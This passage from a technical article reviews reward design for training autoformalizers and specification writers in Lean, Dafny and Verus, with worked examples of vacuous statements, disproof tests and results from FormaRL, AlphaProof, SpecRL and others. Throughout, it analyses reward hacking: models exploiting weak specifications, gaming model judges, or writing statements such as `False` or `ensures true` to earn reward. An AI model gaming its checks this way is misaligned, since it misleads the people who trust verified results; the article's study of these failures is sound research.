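where R_sem is 1 if a judge approves the translation and R_ver is 1 if Lean accepts it. Unlike in FormaRL, a translation that passes only one check still earns half the maximum, so writing `False` for every problem would earn 1 each time. A faithful translation earns 2, and this difference was apparently enough to prevent a collapse.

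In the second stage, the autoformalizer writes several translations of each problem. Those that pass both checks go to a prover, and training makes the autoformalizer prefer the translations the prover proves over those it doesn't. LeanScorer measured faithfulness before and after this stage, with one translation per problem.

| | miniF2F before | miniF2F after | Exam problems before | Exam problems after |
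|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts | 92% | 99% | 88% | 93% |
| Lean accepts and LeanScorer approves | 69% | 79% | 45% | 50% |

Measured faithfulness rose slightly after training on prover success. Among translations that Lean accepted, the share that LeanScorer approved rose from 75% to 80% on miniF2F and from 51% to 54% on the exam problems. The order of the steps probably helped, because translations that the judge rejected never reached the prover.

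But a preference for proved statements can magnify the errors that the judge misses. Suppose 6% of approved translations are unfaithful, and the prover proves 60% of these but only 15% of the faithful ones. Unfaithful translations then make up 20% of the proved statements. The 60% and 15% are invented, but the 6% matches LeanScorer's measured error among the translations it accepts. LeanScorer can't detect this effect reliably, because these are the unfaithful translations that judges tend to approve. Yu, Zhong and colleagues report no human check of faithfulness after the second stage.

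Their proving results give some reason for concern. On the exam problems, their prover proved 13.7% of the human-written statements, 15.6% of the autoformalizer's statements after the first stage and 18.0% after the second. They suggest that the prover has seldom seen the style of the human versions, which spell out every condition, and that some unfaithful translations may have passed the check. They also found statements whose conclusion was simply `True`, which they excluded from the proving results. LeanScorer had approved some of these because the right conditions were present.

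In a related experiment, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, whose verifier checks whether a program meets a formal specification. With no check on the specifications themselves, the average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications rather than implement the intended solutions. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models respond to the verifier's feedback, the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Tan's models could not change the specifications, but an autoformalizer writes the statement itself, so a provability reward would reward it for creating such weaknesses.

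### Whether autoformalizers learn to fool their judges

A model judge can also be exploited. In Zhou's experiments with school mathematics, described earlier, a judge's approval rate rose while accuracy stayed flat. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, whose scores climbed sharply even though accuracy on test problems peaked early. A penalty for moving too far from the original model largely prevented this. FormaRL leaves out that penalty, so it might seem especially vulnerable.

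Huang and colleagues looked for signs of such gaming by reviewing about 100 translations by hand from each of two autoformalizers. They considered 38.8% of the translations from the model trained with FormaRL faithful, and the evaluation judge approved 50.4%. For an existing autoformalizer not trained with FormaRL, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's approval rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so training did not widen the gap, although with samples of this size each gap is uncertain by several points.

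Huang and colleagues also used three judges to compare the existing autoformalizer with another FormaRL model. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge in training, so gaming should have inflated its scores the most. Instead, its scores showed the smallest improvements, 9.2 points on ProofNet and 0.3 on uproof. Qwen2.5-7B's scores showed improvements of 12.1 and 2.4. This is good evidence that the model did not learn to game DeepSeek-V3, but it also casts doubt on the gain on uproof, since 0.3 points is only three problems out of 1,000.

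The quality of the judge still mattered. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the judge in training, 28.5% of the resulting model's translations of uproof problems compiled in Lean, up from 18.6%. But Qwen2.5-7B itself approved only 41% of those that compiled, down from 52%. With the weaker judge, training seems to have optimized mainly for compilation, the easier check to satisfy.

ReForm's results are also reassuring. Human reviewers approved 86.1% of the eight-billion-parameter model's translations on miniF2F and 69.4% on ProofNet, close to the evaluation judge's 87.7% and 65.6%. ReForm's average lead over the best model of similar size was 14.8 points under the evaluation judge and 18.0 under CriticLean-14B, which had supplied the reward for final statements. But this difference comes entirely from one benchmark of 30 competition problems; on the other three, the average lead is nearly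 the same under both judges.

Guo and colleagues' results may show a mild effect. They had three experts review 100 problems from each benchmark. The table gives their system's lead over Goedel-V2-Formalizer-32B, the strongest earlier autoformalizer they tested, according to the judges and to the experts.

| Benchmark | Lead according to the judges | Lead according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMath-Lite | 9.1 points | 3 points |
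| ProverBench | 10.1 points | 4 points |
| CombiBench | 29.1 points | 27 points |

The judges overstated the system's lead on all three. Such a bias is likely because the system was trained on outputs these judges had approved and revises each translation until they approve it. The samples are too small to confirm the bias, and the experts still ranked the system first on all three.

All of this evidence comes from fairly short training runs. FormaRL's main run made three passes over 859 problems, with four translations per problem in each pass, for a total of about 10,300 outputs. ReForm's reinforcement learning lasted 400 steps. The conjecturer in SGS began to fill its statements with disjunctions only after about four million outputs. An autoformalizer trained for that long could find weaknesses that these runs were too short to expose, especially if its judge accepts a third of wrong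 translations, as CriticLean-14B does on ConsistencyCheck.

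## Testing statements by disproof, contradiction and wrong answers

A model judge can misread a statement, but a prover can find some defects without a judge, and Lean can confirm them. If a statement is false, the prover may be able to prove its negation. If its hypotheses contradict each other, the prover may be able to derive a contradiction from them. A statement that includes the answer to a question is too weak if the prover can still prove it after the answer is replaced with a wrong one.

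### An example of each test

Suppose the source says that subtracting a number and then adding it back changes nothing, and the autoformalizer chooses natural numbers:

```lean
example (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a
```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 + 1 is 1 instead of 0. This counterexample proves the negation:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ a b : ℕ, a - b + b = a :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0 1) (by decide)
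```

The negation must cover the whole statement, including "for all a and b". Negating only the conclusion gives the claim that a − b + b never equals a, which is also false, because a = b = 0 is an exception. A prover that did this would find neither a proof nor a disproof. The instructions in *h1* (2026), a paper on a recent prover, require every variable and hypothesis to go inside the negation. They also forbid switching to a disproof just because a proof seems hard.

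For the second test, suppose the source defines D as a + 1, sets a = 4 and asks for a proof that D = 5. The translation leaves out the value of a and applies the definition to every a:

```lean
example (D : ℝ) (h : ∀ a : ℝ, a + 1 = D) : D = 5
```

A program replaces the conclusion with `False` and gives the result to the prover:

```lean
example (D : ℝ) (h : ∀ a : ℝ, a + 1 = D) : False := by
  linarith [h 0, h 1]
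```

The proof applies h to 0 and to 1, which would make D equal to both 1 and 2. The first test cannot detect this defect, because a vacuous statement is true.

For the third test, the source asks for the largest integer whose square is at most 50. The answer is 7, and the translation is

```lean
example : (7 : ℤ)^2 ≤ 50
```

The statement remains provable if 3 replaces 7, so it does not determine the answer. A faithful version, `IsGreatest {n : ℤ | n^2 ≤ 50} 7`, becomes false if 3 or any other wrong answer replaces 7.

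Passing these tests doesn't prove that a statement is sound, since the prover may have missed the disproof, the contradiction or the proof of a wrong answer. Even a perfect prover would miss several defects. The tautology n = n and the padded inequality from the first section pass all three tests, because both are true, have no contradictory hypotheses and contain no answer to replace. The mistranslation that has 4 where its source has 8 also passes, because it is true, its hypothesis is consistent, and it would be false with any remainder other than 1.

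### Contradictory hypotheses in DeepSeek-Prover

Xin and colleagues were already using the contradiction test in 2024, calling it "hypothesis rejection". Together with their quality grades, it left 712,073 statements from 869,659 informal problems. They do not say how many each filter removed.

In one example from Xin and colleagues, the source problem gives a matrix with first row a, b, c, all nonzero, and determinant D, and asks for a proof that D² = 154. The translation assumed that the determinant equals D for all nonzero a, b and c. No D satisfies this hypothesis, because the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, which is 13 if all three numbers are 1 and 12 if a is 2 instead. The prover detected the contradiction. Xin and colleagues then proposed a correction that defines D as the determinant and claims D² = 154 for any nonzero a, b and c. This version is also defective, since D is 13 when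 all three numbers are 1, and 13² is 169. Its hypotheses no longer contradict each other, so only the disproof test can find the error.

The second test also misses contradictions inside the conclusion. Xin and colleagues present a translation much like this one as a success:

```lean
example (c : ℝ) (g : ℝ → ℝ) (hg : ∀ x, g x = x^3 - c * x - 1) :
    (∀ x, g x ≤ 0 → x < -1 ∨ 1 < x) → c = 3
```

The condition in brackets allows g(x) to be zero or negative only if x is below −1 or above 1. But g(0) is −1 for every c, so the condition never holds and the theorem is vacuous. A prover still cannot derive `False` from the hypothesis `hg`, because `hg` is consistent. A program could catch such cases by moving these conditions into the hypotheses before running the test. The autoformalizer did not introduce the flaw, which is also in the informal problem.

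Xin and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the statements were still wrong after filtering. To avoid wasting proof attempts on these, they had the prover try each statement and its negation in parallel and stop once it proved either. Their notation suggests that they kept the hypotheses and negated only the conclusion. If so, the search would have missed many disproofs, and both versions of a vacuous statement would have been provable.

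### Filtering the target problems for SGS

Bailey and colleagues combined disproof with other filters to prepare the target problems for SGS. They started with Goedel-Pset-V1, a large collection of machine-translated problems:

1. They removed every problem that the STP prover solved in more than half of eight attempts.
2. They had a stronger prover, Kimina-Prover-Preview, make eight attempts at each remaining statement and eight at its negation. They removed a problem if the prover proved the negation even once or the statement more than twice.
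3. They drew a random sample of 5,000 problems.
4. They asked GPT-5 mini whether each problem was provable and removed those it called unsolvable, which left 3,323.

The last step removed a third of the sample, although the prover had failed to disprove any of those problems in the second step. One reason is that the prover can easily miss a disproof in eight attempts.

Removing easy problems also raises the share of false statements among those that remain. Suppose 200 of 1,000 statements are false. If the pass-rate cuts remove 600 of the 800 true statements and the prover refutes half of the false ones, 200 true and 100 false statements remain. The share of false statements has risen from a fifth to a third despite the disproofs.

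GPT-5 mini's verdicts are not proofs, so it may have removed some provable problems and kept some false ones. It was also instructed to count a problem with contradictory premises as solvable, and Bailey and colleagues do not mention a separate test for contradictions. The pass-rate cuts would remove most vacuous problems with an obvious contradiction, but one with a hidden contradiction could remain. If the prover later found that contradiction, SGS would count the target as solved.

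### AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs

AlphaProof uses disproof during training instead of filtering the statements beforehand. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind produced the system's 80 million training statements. A fine-tuned version of the language model Gemini translated each informal problem several times, and the developers repeated the process as the model improved. They wanted to raise the chance that at least one translation was correct, and expected AlphaProof to resolve many of the wrong ones quickly.

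A scheduler chooses a statement and decides at random, with equal probability, whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it. For a disproof, AlphaProof moves all the hypotheses back into the statement and negates the whole. It learns from every proof and disproof that Lean accepts. The scheduler's choice of statement depends on earlier results, with these weights from the supplement by Hubert and colleagues:

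| Results so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 attempts, or a mix of successes and failures | 1 |
| No success in at least 8 attempts | 0.1 |
| Proved 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The weights favor statements of a certain difficulty within a fixed collection. AlphaProof soon proves a tautology 12 times in a row, and the scheduler then picks it a thousand times less often than a statement with mixed results. The same happens to a vacuous statement whose hypotheses obviously contradict each other. A false statement drops out after a single disproof, but a mistranslation that is true and hard to prove keeps its full weight.

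The developers trained the autoformalizer on problems that already had a trusted formalization and kept an output only if a low-compute version of AlphaProof could prove the two statements equivalent. This rewarded equivalence rather than provability, so training did not favor easier statements, but the autoformalizer still made many mistakes. Shortly before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), experts judged its translations correct for 60% of 50 older IMO problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. The IMO figure ranged from 81% in algebra to 33% in combinatorics. If similar rates held for the training data, around 30 million of the 80 million statements would be unfaithful, though competition problems of this level are probably harder to translate than most.

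### Variants of a single hard problem

When a longer search doesn't solve a problem, AlphaProof can train on a separate set of variants of that problem. Gemini writes the variants using some of 791 examples, each pairing a problem with a variant. They include simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas, analogous problems and steps of an imagined proof. A conventional program adds more by systematically changing the original problem's hypotheses and conclusion. The most promising variants, such as those whose text is closest to the original's, are the starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds. This yields hundreds of thousands of distinct statements for one problem.

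Before training, Lean checks only that each variant is well formed, so many of them are probably false. For example, the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1 remains true without the condition x ≤ 1, but without 0 ≤ x it fails at x = −1/2. AlphaProof can learn from both by proving the first and disproving the second. Neither can be unfaithful, because a variant has no source to misrepresent. Once AlphaProof has proved the target, the scheduler stops assigning variants of it.

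With 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips, AlphaProof solved 43.7% of 258 past IMO problems. Training on variants raised this to 53.9% with 50 chip-days per problem and to 58.3% with 500. Some of the gain may have come from the extra computing rather than the variants, since 500 chip-days is a thousand times as much computing as the 12-hour search. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, had already added 10.5 points.

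### Whether a mistranslation is a good exercise

Hubert and colleagues argue that every translation is a useful training problem "regardless of its fidelity", because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it and learn from the checked result. Keeping mistranslated statements also avoids wasting compute, since translation took about 100,000 chip-days, more than the 80,000 for the main training run. AlphaProof's results on problems formalized by humans improved throughout that run, so the mistranslations did not prevent it from learning. It is less clear whether they helped, because Hubert and colleagues report no run on faithful statements alone.

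Xin and colleagues trained one model on proofs of statements from their top three quality grades and another on the same amount of data from the bottom two. With 128 attempts per problem, the first solved 42.6% of the miniF2F test problems and the second 38.1%, compared with 27.5% for the base model. Training on the poor statements therefore produced about 70% of the gain from training on the better ones. However, the grades reflected how interesting a statement looked, and the grading model did not compare it with its source, so the results are better evidence about dull statements than about unfaithful ones.

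The argument works for AlphaProof partly because the prover's success does not determine what the autoformalizer writes next. If the autoformalizer were rewarded for provability, easy mistranslations would gradually make up most of the collection. They would still be valid exercises, but the prover would learn little from them. Counting disproofs as successes would not solve this, because a model rewarded for any statement the prover can settle could earn full reward with 2 + 2 = 5, which is as easy to disprove as n = n is to prove.

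The argument also fails when people need the statement itself. Hubert and colleagues accepted unfaithful statements for training, but they had experts formalize the five non-geometry problems of the 2024 IMO by hand. In a side experiment, the autoformalizer translated three of the five correctly. The team also corrected miniF2F before testing on it, because some of its statements were false or had contradictory hypotheses.

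Gemini proposed 500 answers to each IMO problem that asked for one, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each answer. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. AlphaProof later proved the sixth problem's statement with the right answer, and the judges gave the solution full marks, so the wrong answers survived because they were hard to refute, not because the statement was too weak.

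### Wrong outputs as a test of specifications

In software verification, the statement to be proved is a specification of what a program must do. It is nearly always part of the product, because programmers who use the program rely on it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) warns that if a model writes both the program and the specification, a verified program meets only the requirements the model included. The paper therefore fixes the specifications in advance and audits them.

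*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write better specifications. The model receives a finished Dafny program and adds conditions on its inputs, marked `requires`, and on its outputs, marked `ensures`. It also adds notes to help the verifier, such as facts that stay true throughout a loop. Dafny then checks whether the program meets the specification.

A reward for passing this check has the same weakness as a provability reward. Every program meets the specification `ensures true`, which does not constrain the output, and the specification `requires false`, which allows no inputs. These correspond to the two kinds of vacuous statement in Lean.

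To detect weak specifications, Huang and colleagues use wrong outputs. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the language model then suggests plausible wrong outputs. The programs always give the same output for the same input, so the altered outputs are impossible, and an accurate specification should reject them. The reward is the sum of four parts:

- 0.05 if the system can extract Dafny code from the model's answer
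- 0.15 if the code compiles
- 0.30 if the program verifies
- 0.50 times the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects

One program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The tests give 14, 100 and 3 as wrong outputs for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 as a wrong output for the empty list.

| Specification | Verifies | Wrong outputs rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
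| Reasonable attempt that Dafny cannot verify | no | not counted | 0.20 |
| `ensures true`, without a special rule | yes | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |
| For nonempty lists, the output is at least as large as every element | yes | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| The output is also an element of any nonempty list | yes | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| The output is also −1 for the empty list | yes | 4 of 4 | 1 |

Without a special rule, the empty specification would earn more than twice as much as the reasonable attempt. A model could settle on it early and take many training steps to find something better. Huang and colleagues therefore give no reward to specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, or to answers that change the program or tell the verifier to assume something without proof. A rule that matched only those exact phrases would still give 0.50 to `ensures m == m`, where m is the output, so the rule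 would have to cover disguised tautologies too.

### Results and ablations for SpecRL

The main test used 232 programs from programming contests, none of which appeared in the reinforcement learning data. The table shows average results per attempt for a seven-billion-parameter model. The second row is for a reward that replaces the wrong-output tests with a yes-or-no check of whether the new specification provably implies an existing reference.

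| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected | Provably at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the reference | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with SpecRL | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

SpecRL has an advantage in the second column because its model trained on the same kind of test. It also leads in the third, which is more independent. More of its programs also verified, which Huang and colleagues attribute to programs made of several parts. Dafny checks each part using only the specifications of the parts it calls, so one weak specification can make the rest of the program impossible to verify.

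Comparing a specification with a reference can fall short when the reference is weak. In one example, a program searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference specification requires the item to exist if the program reports a match, but requires nothing if it reports no match. It rejects only two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with the reference wrote a specification that also covered a match in the first position and rejected five of the eight. This specification was already stronger than the reference, so it earned full reward, and improving it further would have earned no more. The specification from SpecRL's model covered every position and rejected all eight.

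Huang and colleagues tested two parts of the reward by removing each from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without the wrong-output tests, the share of wrong outputs that the specifications rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%, and fewer programs verified. Without the requirement that programs verify, the share rejected rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to write specifications so strict that the programs often could not meet them, or Dafny could not prove that they did. They report no run without the rule against empty specifications, so it is unclear how often the model would have written them.

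A specification can reject every sampled wrong output and still allow another. The method also treats the program's behaviour as correct. If the program has a bug, a specification that describes the buggy behaviour exactly earns full reward, while one that states what the programmer intended fails verification.

### Self-play on verified code

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built a self-play system for Verus, a tool that verifies programs written in the language Rust. One model writes specifications, and another writes programs to meet them. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification and trains on at most one verified program per specification. The system then labels each specification by pass rate:

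- easy: at least 80%
- medium: at least 20% but below 80%
- hard: above 0 but below 20%
- impossible: 0

In the next round, the writer sees three examples from each group and has to produce equal numbers of new specifications for each level.

After training on a separate set of problems, a three-billion-parameter solver wrote a verified program in a single attempt for 25.3% of problems in one benchmark and 16.2% in another. Expert iteration without new specifications solved 11.0% of each. Wilf and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and averaged nine scores across three benchmarks.

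| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3% |
| No difficulty labels in the prompt | 40.9% |
| Same examples in every prompt | 38.7% |
| Training on unverified programs too | 27.9% |

Verification made the biggest difference. The labels added only 2.4 points and gave the writer only rough control over difficulty. The average pass rate was 36% when the system requested hard specifications and 55% when it requested easy ones.

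Wilf and colleagues' system barely checks the specifications that its solver has to meet. They describe verification as a signal that a model cannot exploit, which is true of the solver once it has been given a specification. To check the specification itself, the system attaches it to a dummy program and has Verus check that it is well formed. Verus does not verify the dummy program, so contradictory conditions could pass, although Wilf and colleagues say the check also shows that the specification is consistent. The Verus equivalent of `ensures true` could pass too. The solver would satisfy it every time, so the system would label it easy and could show it to the writer as an example.

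The system probably avoids collapse because nothing rewards the writer for such specifications. The writer's weights stay fixed, as in the frozen version of SGS, but its examples change every round. The gains on human-derived benchmarks suggest that many of its specifications were useful, although Wilf and colleagues do not report how many were too weak.

SpecRL's test would be hard to add to self-play, because it needs a correct program whose outputs it can alter, and in self-play the specification is written before the program. Developers could instead look for two verified programs that give different outputs for the same input. With `ensures true`, one program could return 0 and another 1, and both would verify. Such a difference is not always a defect, since a specification may deliberately allow several outputs, such as any position at which a number appears in a list.
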